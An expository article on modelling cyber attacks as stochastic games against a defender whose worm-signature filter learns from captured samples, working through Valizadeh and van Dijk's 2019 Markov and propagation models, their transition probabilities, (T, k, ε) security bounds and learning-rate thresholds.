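# Cyber Attack and Defence as a Repeated Game with a Learning Defender

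## Attackers, defenders and the kinds of model used

A learning-defender model is a mathematical model of a cyber attack in which the attacker makes many small attempts, each attempt may leave evidence, and the defender uses that evidence to block a growing share of later attempts. Such models belong to the game theory of computer security, which treats attack and defence as moves by two opposed players. Researchers use them to work out how far an attacker gets before the defence catches up, and how much that depends on how fast the defender learns. The chief examples are two 2019 papers by Valizadeh and van Dijk, computer scientists at the University of Connecticut. *Toward a Theory of Cyber Attacks* (the Markov paper, after the mathematics it uses) covers attacks in general. *On the Convergence Rates of Learning-based Signature Generation Schemes* (the propagation paper) covers malicious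 software that spreads by itself.

### A worm and a filter that learns

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without anyone's help. An infected machine scans for others by picking internet addresses at random and sending a packet to each. If the computer at an address has the flaw the worm exploits, the packet installs a copy, which starts scanning too. Valizadeh and van Dijk's worked example uses figures from Code Red, a 2001 worm, with 350,000 vulnerable machines among some 4.3 billion possible addresses and 10,188 scans an hour from each infected machine. About one scan in 12,000 therefore finds a vulnerable machine. The rest don't help the attacker, and somebody may be monitoring the addresses they reach.

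Suppose a network sensor captures one scan in a thousand. By the time the worm finds its first new victim, the defender has about a dozen copies of the payload, the part of the packet that does the damage. A program then compares the copies to find what they share. An exploit, the code or input that turns a flaw into control of the machine, usually needs certain bytes to work, such as a return address or the framing of the network protocol, so those bytes recur across the copies. A pattern built from them is a signature. The defender sends the signature to filters at the edge of the network, which drop later packets that match it. A polymorphic worm re-encodes itself for each copy to leave fewer such bytes, so the defender needs more copies.

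The attacker in this case wants a botnet, a collection of compromised machines that one person, the botmaster, controls remotely and can use to send spam or flood websites with traffic. The best opening is a zero-day vulnerability, a flaw the defender does not yet know about and has no patch or signature for. Both 2019 papers start with such a vulnerability. They leave out patching and cleaning infected machines because they cover the early period when most of the vulnerable machines are still vulnerable.

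The defender's usual tool is an intrusion detection and prevention system, which watches for signs of attack and can block what it recognises. Its network sensors read packets as they pass, while its host sensors each run on a single computer and detect anomalies such as an irregular sequence of system calls. A defender may also set up honeypots, which are decoy machines with no legitimate use. Any connection to a honeypot is suspect, so it gives clean evidence, but only when a scan happens to reach it.

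The models reduce most of this machinery to a few quantities. A move is one attempt by the attacker to advance, here one scan aimed at one address. A sample is one observed move or payload from which the defender can learn, and l is the number of samples so far. Learning is incremental when the defender updates the detector with each new sample or batch instead of training it only once. In the propagation paper, Valizadeh and van Dijk assume that every update uses all the samples to date, that the new signature is ready without delay, and that every filter receives it at once. The last two assumptions favor the defender, since a worm keeps spreading while engineers test and distribute a signature.

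With those assumptions in place, one function describes the defender's skill. The detection probability f(l) is the chance that the defender blocks the next move after l samples. If f(200) is 0.9, the attacker's next packet has one chance in ten of getting past the filter once the defender holds 200 samples. That remaining chance, 1 − f(l), is the miss probability, and the learning rate is how quickly it falls as samples accumulate. (In machine learning the same phrase usually means the step size of a training algorithm, which is something else.)

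A false negative is an attack that the detector lets through, so the miss probability is the false-negative rate. A false positive is harmless traffic that the detector marks as hostile. False positives add harmless packets to the samples, which makes the signature less accurate, and a signature that is too broad makes the filter drop legitimate traffic. Valizadeh and van Dijk assume that the less accurate signature slows learning, but they leave out the dropped traffic because it does not change the number of infected machines. As a result, nothing in the model prevents a defender from reaching f = 1 by dropping every packet. The results concern how good a detector has to be, without accounting for the legitimate traffic it would drop.

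By 2019 researchers had published signature generators that, according to their designers' figures, needed only a few samples, even for polymorphic worms. The propagation paper starts from the question of why this kind of malware still spreads if good signatures are so easy to obtain.

### Repeated games and stochastic games

A game, in the mathematical sense, consists of players, the actions each can take, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. A strategy is a rule for choosing a player's action based on what the player has seen so far. Two players' strategies form a Nash equilibrium if neither player could get a higher payoff by changing strategy while the other player's strategy stays the same.

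In a repeated game, in the strict sense, the players play the same game, called the stage game, in every round. *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) gives an example. The game is played on a map of a company's systems, with a line wherever an attacker could get from one foothold to the next. In each round the defender divides a fixed budget among the lines, and the attacker picks a route. Each line on the route costs the attacker more if the defender has spent more on it, and the attacker collects any rewards along the way. The defender then sees the route. The next round begins on the same map with the same budget, and an attacker who reached the customer database in round five has to start from outside again in round six. The players may remember earlier rounds, and this defender remembers every attack, but that memory can change only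 their strategies, not the game they play in the next round.

A stochastic game, or Markov game, is always in some state, and the players' actions and chance together determine the next state. Lloyd Shapley defined these games in 1953. According to *Stochastic games* (Solan and Vieille, 2015), his was the first general dynamic model of a game. A repeated game is a stochastic game with only one state.

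*Game Strategies in Network Security* (Lye and Wing, 2002) gives an early computed example for computer networks. The network has a public web server, with a file server and a workstation behind it. A state records what runs on each machine, whether the attacker holds an account there, whether data has gone missing, and how heavy the traffic is. An attacker who breaks into the web server can deface the website and leave, or plant a sniffer (a program that captures passwords from network traffic) and come back later for the files on the workstation. The administrator can remove the stolen account, restart the service, or install a program that detects sniffers. Lye and Wing measure most payoffs in minutes of the administrator's recovery time: 10 to restart a service, 99 for a defaced website, and a deliberately large 999 for stolen financial data.

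Lye and Wing then computed a Nash equilibrium. Just after breaking into the web server, the attacker defaces the site with probability 0.33, plants the sniffer with probability 0.10, and does nothing with probability 0.57, though Lye and Wing disregard this last option when interpreting the result. Defacement is more likely than planting the sniffer, even though the sniffer leads to a larger reward, because the administrator may find the sniffer first. The administrator removes the account and restarts the service with probability 0.67, and installs the detector without removing the intruder with probability only 0.19. This is a stochastic game because a break-in lasts, so the attacker's next choice starts from a compromised network.

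When both players' strategies are fixed, a stochastic game becomes a Markov chain, in which the probability of moving to each state at the next step depends only on the current state. *Markov Modeling of Moving Target Defense Games* (Maleki, Valizadeh and colleagues, 2016) uses a Markov chain to study a server that hides by changing its network address at random moments while an attacker tries the addresses one by one. The state is the number of addresses the attacker has tried since the last change. From any state, the server may change its address, which resets the count to zero; the attacker may try an address and miss, which raises the count by one; or the attacker may find the server and win.

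The learning-defender model is also a stochastic game, though it is loosely called a repeated game. Its state is a pair (i, l), where i is the number of successes the attacker has had and l is the number of samples the defender holds. The attack begins at (0, 0). A scan sent from state (3, 0) meets a filter that has no samples to learn from, while the same scan sent from (3, 500) may have almost no chance of success. The attacker's own earlier moves have changed the odds, which is why Valizadeh and van Dijk speak of a "game of consequences". Besides f(l), the transition probabilities depend chiefly on the success probability p, which is the chance that a move would succeed with no defender present, and on the sampling probability σ, which is the chance that the defender captures a move as a sample.

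The model is a game only in a loose sense, because the attacker keeps attacking, the defender keeps learning, and neither weighs one action against another. Valizadeh and van Dijk chose this design deliberately. They object that equilibrium models need so many case-specific assumptions about actions and payoffs that the results do not carry over to other settings. Instead, they ask, as a cryptographer would, how likely an attacker with T moves is to reach k successes. A system counts as secure for a given T and k if that probability stays below a small threshold for every attacker limited to T moves. This approach avoids having to estimate what a stolen file is worth to the attacker, but an attacker who notices that the scans are failing can switch to another action only if the modeller adds that option by hand.

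### From Lye and Wing to the learning defender

In 1997 Paul Syverson proposed using stochastic games to reason about honest and hostile machines on a network, and in 1999 David Burke wrote a master's thesis on repeated games of information warfare. Lye and Wing, who discuss both, computed an example of Syverson's proposal in 2002 and published a journal version in 2005. They acknowledge that they picked 18 of the network's roughly four billion possible states by hand, set the transition probabilities by intuition, and report the one equilibrium they found, though there may be others. More important here, the attacker's and the administrator's strategies are both stationary, meaning that they depend on the current state and never on time or history. If the administrator keeps restoring the network, an attack under way on the web server's software has the same one-half probability of bringing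 it down on the hundredth occasion as on the first. Barth and colleagues modelled a defender who does learn from past attacks, and proved that over a long enough game this defender does nearly as well as the best fixed plan made with full knowledge of the system.

The other source is moving target defence, the practice of changing a system's configuration so that an attacker's knowledge becomes out of date. Maleki and colleagues studied how soon the attacker first wins, rather than the game's equilibrium. For a server hiding among 256 addresses, with hops and probes equally frequent, their bound puts the attacker's chance of success within 16 time steps at no more than about one in 16, but after 256 steps it guarantees nothing. The defence is far stronger when there are several hidden targets and the attacker must know the locations of a set number of them at the same time. But their defender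 hops at a fixed rate, whatever the attacker does. Valizadeh and van Dijk kept the Markov chain and added the counter l, which lets the defender learn. They write that they know of no earlier work on learning in adversarial games, although Barth and colleagues had published such work nine years before. Their new contribution was to include the defender's evidence in the state of the game and make the chance of blocking each move depend on it. A few months later, the propagation paper put the same f(l) into the equations that epidemiologists use for disease. It compared the result with older "static" models of worms, whose infection and removal rates do not respond to anything the defender has observed.

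The outcome then depends on f(l). How quickly must the miss probability fall for the attacker to stall at a few dozen machines, and what happens if learning begins only after the first several hundred samples? How much does a static model's forecast differ for the same outbreak? The 2019 papers do not establish whether real signature generators and intrusion detectors learn fast enough, which would have to be measured. In the Markov paper, Valizadeh and van Dijk bound the progress of an attacker who uses several exploits at once, with a separate detection probability for each, but the bound helps only if the defender learns to detect every exploit fast enough. Neither paper settles whether the defender can still contain an attacker who feeds it false samples, or one who also learns.

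## The game move by move

In the Markov paper, Valizadeh and van Dijk use states (i, l) that form a grid, and an attack is a walk across it from (0, 0). Each move by the attacker can leave the state unchanged, add a success to i, add a sample to l, or add both. Neither i nor l ever decreases, because the attacker keeps every captured machine and the defender keeps every sample. The attacker knows i but not l, so if its scans start to fail, it can only guess how much the defender has learned.

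### What can happen to one scan

A scan packet has to pass through a filter to reach the target, and the filter blocks it with probability f(l). Meanwhile, a network tap sends a copy of the packet to a classifier, a program that picks out suspicious traffic for analysis. The classifier flags the copy with probability σ, and each flagged copy gives the defender a sample.

If the packet gets past the filter, it reaches a vulnerable machine with probability p, a honeypot with probability h, or neither. For a worm that picks addresses at random, p is the number of vulnerable machines divided by the number of addresses, and h is the number of honeypots divided by the same total. A honeypot gives the defender a sample even when the classifier misses the packet. If both catch the same packet, l still goes up by only one.

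Valizadeh and van Dijk treat the two results as independent because the filter acts on the packet as it passes and the classifier works on a copy. The chance that the defender both blocks and samples a move is then f(l) times σ. This assumption is convenient but open to doubt, because a payload disguised well enough to get past the filter may get past the classifier for the same reason. The samples would then come mostly from packets that the filter already recognises, and the defender would learn less from them than one would expect from their number.

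The defender can also learn from a blocked move, because the classifier already has its own copy of the packet when the filter drops it. That copy gives further evidence of which payload bytes stay the same and which vary. A blocked packet therefore adds to l with the same probability σ as a packet that gets through.

Multiplying these chances together gives four transition probabilities, with f standing for f(l):

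| Result of the move | Next state | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side advances | (i, l) | (1 − σ)[1 − (1 − f)(p + h)] |
| Attacker advances alone | (i + 1, l) | (1 − σ)(1 − f)p |
| Both advance | (i + 1, l + 1) | σ(1 − f)p |
| Defender advances alone | (i, l + 1) | σ[1 − (1 − f)p] + (1 − σ)(1 − f)h |

The attacker advances alone when the filter misses the packet (1 − f), the packet finds a vulnerable machine (p), and the classifier overlooks the copy (1 − σ). Valizadeh and van Dijk call this a "perfect move" because the attacker wins a machine and the defender learns nothing. If the first two events occur but the classifier catches the copy (σ), both sides advance. The state stays the same when the classifier overlooks the copy and either the filter blocks the packet or the packet reaches an address of no interest to either side. The defender advances alone if the classifier catches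 the copy of a packet that wins no machine, whether or not the filter blocked the packet, or if the classifier overlooks the copy but the packet reaches a honeypot.

Adding the rows in which the attacker succeeds gives a probability of (1 − f)p on any move. Adding those in which the defender gains a sample gives σ + (1 − σ)(1 − f)h. As the filter improves, the classifier keeps collecting samples at the rate σ, but the honeypots collect fewer because only packets that get past the filter can reach them. A defender with honeypots and no classifier (σ = 0) would gain an average of h/p samples for every machine lost throughout the attack. With as many honeypots as vulnerable machines, the defender would lose about 1,000 machines while collecting 1,000 samples.

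### A worked example

Suppose p = 0.1, σ = 0.5 and h = 0, and the miss probability 1 − f(l) is 1/(l + 1). One move in ten would succeed without a defender, and the classifier catches half of all moves. This defender learns very quickly, because one sample halves the chance that a packet gets through and nine samples cut it to a tenth.

| Result of the move | l = 0 | l = 1 | l = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
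| Neither side advances | 0.45 | 0.475 | 0.495 |
| Attacker advances alone | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.005 |
| Both advance | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.005 |
| Defender advances alone | 0.45 | 0.475 | 0.495 |

The numbers come in equal pairs because the classifier is as likely to catch a packet as to miss it.

Suppose the first scan reaches an empty address and the classifier catches it. The state moves from (0, 0) to (0, 1), which had a probability of 0.45. The second scan gets past the filter, which now blocks half of all scans, finds a vulnerable machine and escapes the classifier. The state becomes (1, 1). This outcome had a probability of 0.025, half what it would have been on the first move. The filter blocks the third scan, but the classifier samples it, so the state becomes (1, 2). The defender had a 0.475 chance of advancing alone on that move, made up of 0.25 for a blocked packet and 0.225 for one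 that got through and hit nothing. The whole path has a probability of about 0.005. The attacker has gained one machine, but the chance of success on the next move is 0.033, down from 0.1 at the start.

An attacker who took a machine on the first scan and left samples on the next two would also be at (1, 2), with the same prospects, because only the totals matter. Every sample counts the same, even if it is nearly identical to the last one, and the filter is the same whether the attacker has five machines or 500.

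Over 10,000 moves, this attacker can expect about 1.8 successes, compared with 1,000 if there were no defender. Much of the defender's advantage comes from learning from blocked moves. If the defender could learn only from packets that got through, each improvement in the filter would slow the collection of new samples. After 10,000 moves, the defender would have about 100 samples instead of 5,000, and the attacker would control about 20 machines.

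Valizadeh and van Dijk use the same grid for a defender who cannot block anything, and f stays at zero throughout. The attacker has to find a set number of hidden machines before the defender collects a set number of samples. If the defender finishes first, the machines move to new addresses and the attacker has to start again. With p = 0.1, σ = 0.5 and a threshold of 20 samples, the attacker gets about 40 probes and finds about four machines before they move.

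### The security guarantee

Valizadeh and van Dijk call a system (T, k, ε)-secure if any attacker limited to T moves reaches k successes with probability at most ε. They adapted this definition from cryptography, where a cipher counts as secure if nobody with a given amount of computing time has more than a tiny chance of breaking it. They added k because a cipher is usually either broken or intact, whereas an attacker on a network may hold five machines or 50,000. The value of k depends on the attacker's goal. A botmaster wants as many machines as possible, while a spy may prefer to stop after a few because each further infection risks discovery.

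The budget T is a number of moves, which can be converted into time or money. If a move takes one second and the attacker never holds more than k machines, an attack lasting an hour has at most 3,600 × k moves. If the attacker pays to rent a computer for each move, T limits spending.

Valizadeh and van Dijk give an example with the Code Red figures, a sampling probability of 0.05, and a miss probability of 1/(l/1000 + 1). They estimate that the attacker's chance of infecting 130 machines within a month is at most 2^−128, or about 3 in 10^39. This is a long extrapolation, because they computed the bound only for attacks of up to 16,384 moves, while a single Code Red machine makes about 7.6 million scans in a month. Their method was cautious, though. The number of machines the bound allowed grew by less with each doubling of the budget, but they assumed it would keep growing at the last computed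 rate.

This kind of guarantee is useful to people whose systems can survive a limited number of break-ins. Dodis and Rabin, in *Cryptography and Game Theory*, describe protocols that let a group of computers calculate a joint result, such as the highest bid in an auction, without revealing their private inputs. Some of these protocols stay secure as long as the attacker controls fewer than half of the computers. If an attacker is very unlikely to reach half within T moves, the owners can keep trusting the protocol by renewing their keys before those T moves are up, which forces the attacker to start over.

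The Markov paper generally aims for a bound on ε that is polynomial in T and negligible in k. Doubling the budget then multiplies the bound by at most a fixed factor, while each further machine the attacker needs divides it by a fixed factor. Whether a defender can achieve this depends on how fast f(l) approaches 1. In cryptography, k corresponds to the length of the key, which the defender can increase for more safety. On a network the attacker chooses k, and an attacker who needs only one machine can choose k = 1. In the worked example, the attacker captures at least one machine within 10,000 moves with probability 0.84, even against a defender who learns that quickly. The containment level, which is the number of successes the attacker reaches with probability one half, is about two. That is an excellent result against an attacker building a botnet, but it doesn't help if the first machine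 captured holds the customer database.

The payoffs are the hardest to defend of the assumptions that Valizadeh and van Dijk object to in equilibrium models. Lye and Wing's payoff of 999 minutes for stolen financial data helped determine which strategies were in equilibrium, and an attacker with other priorities might act quite differently. According to Dodis and Rabin, game theorists assume that every player is rational and wants to maximise a payoff. Cryptographers instead leave motives out of the model, assume that some parties are honest, and protect them against malicious parties who may behave in any way, even irrationally. The (T, k, ε) definition follows the cryptographers, but it doesn't help the defender choose what to do. An administrator can use an equilibrium to decide how often to restart a server, but can use the guarantee only to check whether existing defences are good enough.

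### The assumptions behind the numbers

The defender in the model is one central system that sees and filters all the traffic. Valizadeh and van Dijk are thinking of software-defined networking, in which a central program controls the whole network. This fairly describes some company networks and data centres, but Code Red spread across the internet, which nobody controls centrally. In the propagation paper, Valizadeh and van Dijk leave out sensors on individual computers because it would be unrealistic to assume that every device had one, yet they assume filters that cover the entire address space. If 5 per cent of the attacker's packets travel by routes without a filter, the miss probability can never fall below 0.05. Whenever the miss probability has a minimum above zero, an attacker with a budget proportional to k wins almost certainly.

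The assumption of instant signatures matters more as the worm captures more machines. A hundred machines scanning at Code Red's speed send about 17,000 packets a minute, so a defender who takes a minute to produce and distribute a signature faces that many moves at the old detection probability. Valizadeh and van Dijk set aside speed, bandwidth and reliability as matters of performance rather than security, but that distinction is hard to maintain when an attack grows by the minute.

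The Markov paper leaves out false positives because a false alarm changes neither i nor l. That is true by definition, since l counts only genuine samples, but the defender cannot observe l directly. Suppose that 1,000 harmless packets pass for every attack packet, and that the classifier flags half of the attack packets and 1 per cent of the harmless ones. The pool of suspicious traffic then holds 20 harmless packets for each real sample, and the program that builds the signature has to cope with the mixture. In the propagation paper, Valizadeh and van Dijk allow for slower learning with a constant, A, which is roughly the number of samples the defender needs before the miss probability falls noticeably. A can represent the delay, but somebody would have to measure it for each classifier and each network.

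Keeping p constant is easier to justify. In reality, p falls during an attack as the worm uses up the vulnerable machines. If K of N addresses are vulnerable and the attacker never retries a captured machine, the chance of success after i captures is (K − i)/(N − i). Valizadeh and van Dijk use the largest value of p throughout, which favours the attacker and makes their upper bounds conservative. The effect is small if the defender contains the attack early. For Code Red, 350 infections reduce p by only 0.1 per cent. In the propagation paper, they checked this by simulating the outbreak 100 times with a constant p and 100 times with a falling one, against a defender who learned fast enough to contain it. The average numbers of infections were almost the same.

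Inside a company, p may rise instead. An intruder who finds an administrator's password on the fourth machine may be able to get into all the others. Using the largest p still gives a correct bound, but if that p is close to 1, the bound may be too loose to be reassuring.

Finally, the function f(l) describes a single method of attack, which stays the same throughout the game. Valizadeh and van Dijk argue that worms behave this way in practice because attackers usually release them and leave them alone. They knew of attacks designed to mislead signature generators, but wrote in 2019 that nobody had yet seen one outside research. An attacker who changes exploits can make the defender's existing samples worthless. That would be a large step back on the grid, and the model doesn't allow steps back.

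### Whether this is a game

Once p, σ, h and f(l) are fixed, the players have no decisions left to make. A game theorist could reasonably object that the model is only a stochastic process, even though it names two players. *Toward a Theory of Cyber Attacks* presents the model as a Markov game, but in 2016 Maleki and colleagues, including both Valizadeh and van Dijk, had offered their Markov models for use "rather than" game theory. By contrast, *Adaptive MTD Security Using Markov Game Modeling* (2019) models an attack on a cloud network as a two-player zero-sum game, in which whatever one player gains the other loses.

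The objection is weaker than it looks if the attacker can only attack or wait. Maleki and colleagues argued that the best attacker in their game never waits, since the defender might use the pause to move a machine that the attacker had already found. Waiting doesn't help in the learning game either, because the defender never forgets a sample. The defender also has no reason to hold back, because the model attaches no penalty to blocking or learning. Both sides already follow their best strategies, but only because the model gives them so few to choose from.

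An attacker with a wider choice of moves has something to optimise. Suppose the attacker in the worked example could scan more quietly, so that each move succeeded half as often (p = 0.05) but the classifier caught only one in ten (σ = 0.1). The noisy method is slightly better over ten moves, with 0.45 expected successes against 0.41, but over 10,000 moves it yields only 1.8 against the quiet method's 3.7. The better choice depends on the budget, and the Markov paper doesn't model a player who makes that choice. The paper's simulated worm attack has a similar gap. The defender wins once f(l) passes a threshold, on the assumption that the attacker then gives up. But the attacker cannot see l and would have to infer the defender's progress from a run of failures.

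Valizadeh and van Dijk can defend the word "game" by pointing out that cryptographers have long used it for something very similar. Shoup (2004), in *Sequences of Games*, describes the usual form, in which an adversary plays against a "challenger" who follows a script. To test an encryption scheme, the adversary submits two messages, the challenger encrypts one of them at random, and the adversary guesses which it was. The scheme is secure if no efficient adversary can do noticeably better than a coin toss. The game has no payoffs or equilibrium, and the challenger doesn't optimise anything. The learning defender is a challenger in this sense, and f(l) is part of its script.

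The Markov paper's guarantee is narrower than Shoup's. Shoup's proofs of security must cover every method an adversary could use within the time limit. In the Markov paper, p, σ and f(l) already describe the attacker's methods, so "any attacker" means any attacker who fits that description. For the full cryptographic guarantee, f(l) would have to hold against the most skilful attacker the defender might face. Valizadeh and van Dijk acknowledge this and list estimating f(l) against a "worst-case adversary" as future work.

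They place the real contest at what they call a "metalevel", before the first scan. The attacker looks for an exploit that the defender will be slow to learn, and the defender builds a learning system without knowing which exploit will come. These strategic choices determine which f(l) applies. The attacker has a much easier task, because it needs only one exploit that the defender learns too slowly, while the defender has to learn fast enough against every exploit the attacker might find.

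## How the defender's learning rate limits the attacker

### Adding up the misses

Whether a given f(l) is fast enough comes down to a sum. The argument follows from the transition probabilities in a few lines, though neither of the 2019 papers states it as a theorem. Take a network without honeypots (h = 0) and keep p constant. While the defender holds l samples, each scan succeeds with probability p(1 − f(l)) and gives the defender a new sample with probability σ. The defender waits 1/σ scans on average for that sample, and the attacker can expect p(1 − f(l))/σ successes in the meantime. By the time the defender holds L samples, the attacker's expected total is

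(p/σ) × [(1 − f(0)) + (1 − f(1)) + … + (1 − f(L − 1))].

The ratio p/σ is the number of successes the attacker gains per leaked sample when there is no filter. The bracket is the sum of the miss probabilities, and it depends only on how the defender learns. In the earlier worked example, p = 0.1 and σ = 0.5, so the attacker would gain 0.2 successes per sample without a filter. Over 10,000 moves, the defender collects about 5,000 samples, and the miss probabilities 1/(l + 1) add up to 9.1. Multiplying 0.2 by 9.1 gives the 1.8 successes in that example.

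Scanning faster doesn't change p/σ, because it speeds up both the capture of machines and the leaking of samples by the same factor. A worm that scans ten times as fast captures the same total number of machines, but sooner. To raise the total, the attacker has to leave fewer samples per scan or find targets more reliably, for instance by using a list of addresses already known to be vulnerable.

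Given unlimited time, the attacker's expected total stays bounded only if the sum of misses converges. For a miss probability that falls like 1/l^a, it converges when a is greater than 1 and grows without limit otherwise. The difference shows up slowly near the boundary:

| Miss probability after l samples | Sum over 10,000 samples | Sum over 1,000,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Stuck at 5 per cent | 500 | 50,000 |
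| (l + 1)^(−0.5) | 198.5 | 1,998.5 |
| (l + 1)^(−0.9) | 15.7 | 30.4 |
| (l + 1)^(−1) | 9.8 | 14.4 |
| (l + 1)^(−1.5) | 2.59 | 2.61 |
| (l + 1)^(−2) | 1.64 | 1.64 |

Multiplying these sums by p/σ gives the expected number of machines lost. At 0.2 successes per sample, the defender stuck at a 5 per cent miss rate loses 100 machines over 10,000 samples, while the one with a = 2 loses a third of a machine. The defender with a = 0.5 blocks 99 per cent of scans by the end, so its finished signature would do very well in a test, but by then it has lost about 40 machines and it will continue to lose more.

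The slowing constant A matters as much as the exponent over any realistic period. If the miss probability is (A/(A + l))^a with a above 1, the miss probabilities sum to roughly A/(a − 1), so a defender whose A is ten times larger loses about ten times as many machines. With a = 1 and A = 1,000, the sum after 10,000 samples is about 2,400, compared with 198.5 for a defender with a = 0.5 and A = 1. The defender with a = 1 has the better exponent but doesn't catch up until both have collected about 26 million samples.

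A defender may care more about the risk of an unusually bad outcome than about the expected total. The published theorems deal with the probability w that the attacker reaches k successes within T moves.

### A defender who stops improving

Valizadeh and van Dijk call learning "stagnating" if the miss probability never falls below some fixed τ greater than zero. They prove that the attacker's chance of winning is then at least

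w ≥ 1 − k(1 − τp)^(T/k).

To see why, we can assume in the defender's favour that the miss probability is τ from the first move, so each move succeeds with probability τp. We divide the T moves into k equal blocks. The attacker wins if every block contains a success. A block of T/k moves has no success with probability (1 − τp)^(T/k), so the probability that at least one of the k blocks has no success is at most k(1 − τp)^(T/k).

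Suppose p = 0.1, τ = 0.05 and the attacker wants 100 machines. According to the formula, about 184,000 moves guarantee the attacker a 99 per cent chance of winning. The attacker actually needs closer to 25,000, because its successes don't have to arrive one per block. The overestimate is harmless here because it only understates how badly the defender does.

The result rules out the guarantee that Valizadeh and van Dijk want, in which w is at most polynomial in T and negligible in k. They write that an attacker with a budget of c moves per desired success almost always wins. By the law of large numbers, any fixed c above 1/(τp) is enough when k is large, although the formula, read strictly, requires c to grow slightly with k to offset the factor k in front. For the defender who misses 5 per cent, this threshold is 200 moves per machine and never rises.

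### A defender whose misses fall as the inverse square

The main positive theorem in the Markov paper assumes that the miss probability is at most d/(l + 2)^2 for some constant d. The attacker's chance of winning is then at most

w ≤ [e^(1/(1 − σ))/(1 − σ)] × T^(1 + 1/(1 − σ)) × [(1 − σ)pd/σ]^k.

The bound varies as a power of the time T and exponentially with the number of successes k. It shrinks as k grows only if the last bracket is below 1, which requires d < σ/(p(1 − σ)). The theorem also requires T to be no larger than e^(k(1 − σ)/σ − 1), but this condition rarely matters because the limit on T grows exponentially with k.

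A defender with no samples blocks nothing, so 1 − f(0) = 1, which is within the limit of d/4 only if d is at least 4. In the worked example, where p = 0.1 and σ = 0.5, d must therefore lie between 4 and 10. At d = 4, the defender must stop more than half of all scans after one sample and 96 per cent after eight.

With those figures the bound becomes about 14.8 × T^3 × 0.4^k. Doubling the attacker's time multiplies the bound by eight, and each further machine the attacker needs cuts it by 60 per cent. For 10,000 moves, the bound drops below one half at k = 34. By contrast, the sum of misses gives this attacker an expected total of only about half a success, even with unlimited time. The theorem gets the form of the guarantee right, but the figure of 34 is not a forecast.

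For defenders that start slowly, the theorem often gives no useful limit on the attacker. A defender with a = 2 and slowing constant A needs d = A^2, so A = 1,000 means d = 1,000,000. For a worm with Code Red's p of 0.0000815, the last bracket then falls below 1 only if the classifier catches nearly 99 per cent of the packets. Yet summing the misses gives an expected 1.6 infections with a classifier that catches just 5 per cent.

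Valizadeh and van Dijk start the proof by leaving out every move on which neither side advances. They also let the game continue until the defender holds T samples, which favours the attacker because T moves can yield at most T samples. The remaining moves form a walk across the grid in which every step adds a success, a sample or both. They then add up the probabilities of all the walks that reach k.

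Each success contributes a factor containing the miss probability at that point. The proof must control both the number of ways to spread k successes over the defender's successive levels of knowledge and the steps on which both sides advance together. To do this, it writes the miss probability at level l as the product of two equal square roots, each proportional to 1/(l + 2). Taking the constants out of all k successes gives a constant raised to the power k. The square roots then give a product of terms like 1 + c/(l + 1), one for each level. The logarithm of this product grows no faster than c × log T, so the product is at most a power of T. Summing over the levels at which the attack could end adds one more factor of T.

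The proof also requires that f never fall, because it replaces a sum with an integral, which is guaranteed to be an upper bound only if misses never increase. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026), which models a defender who repairs flaws as attackers reveal them, makes the same assumption explicitly. The defender in that model fixes each reported flaw by the next round and never loses protection already gained. According to the paper, a stored test may in practice stay in the database even after the defence starts failing it again.

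### Why 2 is not the threshold

Valizadeh and van Dijk recommend an exponent of at least 2, "with a proof for a = 2". This threshold comes from their method of proof and doesn't show that a defender with a = 1.5 fails. The proof splits the miss probability into square roots and requires the sum of those roots to grow no faster than log T. The root of 1/l^2 is 1/l, whose sum grows like log T. With a = 1.5, the root is 1/l^0.75, whose sum grows like the fourth root of T, and the resulting bound is exponential in that fourth root.

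A more direct argument avoids the split. Like the sum of misses, it follows from the model and is not a published theorem. The numbers of successes the attacker gains at different levels of the defender's knowledge are independent of one another, so the total N is a sum of independent counts. Janson (2017), in *Tail bounds for sums of geometric and exponential variables*, uses the classical method for sums of this kind. For any number z above 1, the probability that N reaches k is at most the average of z^N divided by z^k. Because the counts are independent, the average of z^N is the product of the averages for each level. If z is small enough that p(z − 1) is no more than σ/2, each level contributes at most 1 + 2(z − 1)(p/σ)(1 − f(l)). Multiplying these together gives

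w ≤ e^(2(z − 1)(p/σ)S) / z^k,

where S is the sum of misses over the samples the defender could collect.

This gives three cases, depending on how S grows. If a is above 1, S levels off, T drops out of the bound, and the attacker's chance is exponentially small in k however long the attack lasts. If a equals 1, S grows like log T, so the numerator is a power of T. This is enough to meet the standard of a bound polynomial in T and negligible in k. In the worked example, where the miss probability is 1/(l + 1), setting z = 3.5 gives a bound of about 1.8 × T/3.5^k. For 10,000 moves, this bound falls below one half at k = 9.

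When a is below 1, the guarantee fails. The expected number of successes grows like T^(1 − a), so a patient attacker can reach any k with a budget that is only polynomial in k. With a = 0.5, the budget needed is roughly proportional to k^2, so doubling the size of the botnet takes about four times as many scans. The defender is still much better off than under stagnation, where doubling it takes only twice as many.

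The real threshold for the cryptographic guarantee is therefore a = 1, and a defender who wants a fixed ceiling that holds indefinitely needs a value slightly above 1. Valizadeh and van Dijk found the same threshold a few months later using differential equations, in which infections stay bounded for every exponent above 1.

Learning theory suggests that many defenders will be close to that line. According to *A Theory of Universal Learning* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020), the classical worst-case analysis leaves only two possibilities when some rule available to the learner fits the examples perfectly: the best achievable error falls as 1/n with n examples, which is a = 1, or the problem cannot be learned in that sense. For one fixed source of examples, the error may fall much faster, even exponentially. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (Novikov, 2026) derives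 power-law curves with exponents always below 1 for learners who keep meeting rare situations from a heavy-tailed distribution. Neither paper measures a signature generator, but a defender who keeps facing unusual variants of an exploit may learn at the slower rate described in the second.

### Learning that starts late

The model so far has assumed that the defender learns something from the first sample, but a real signature generator may need a minimum number of payloads before it can produce a usable signature. Valizadeh and van Dijk represent this with a learning delay L*. f(l) stays at zero until the defender has L* samples, then begins to rise.

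During the delay, the sum of misses grows by 1 with every sample, so the attacker expects to gain L* × p/σ successes before the defence begins. At 0.2 successes per sample, the defender expects to lose 20 machines during a delay of 100 samples. If the attacker needs no more than that, the attack will probably be over before the delay ends, and no later improvement in the defence can change the result.

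The published theorem turns this into a probability. It chooses some number k* of at least L* + 1 and asks how likely the attacker is to exceed it before the defender has L* samples. Without honeypots, that chance is at most

L* × [(1 − σ)p/(σ + (1 − σ)p)]^((k* − 1)/L*).

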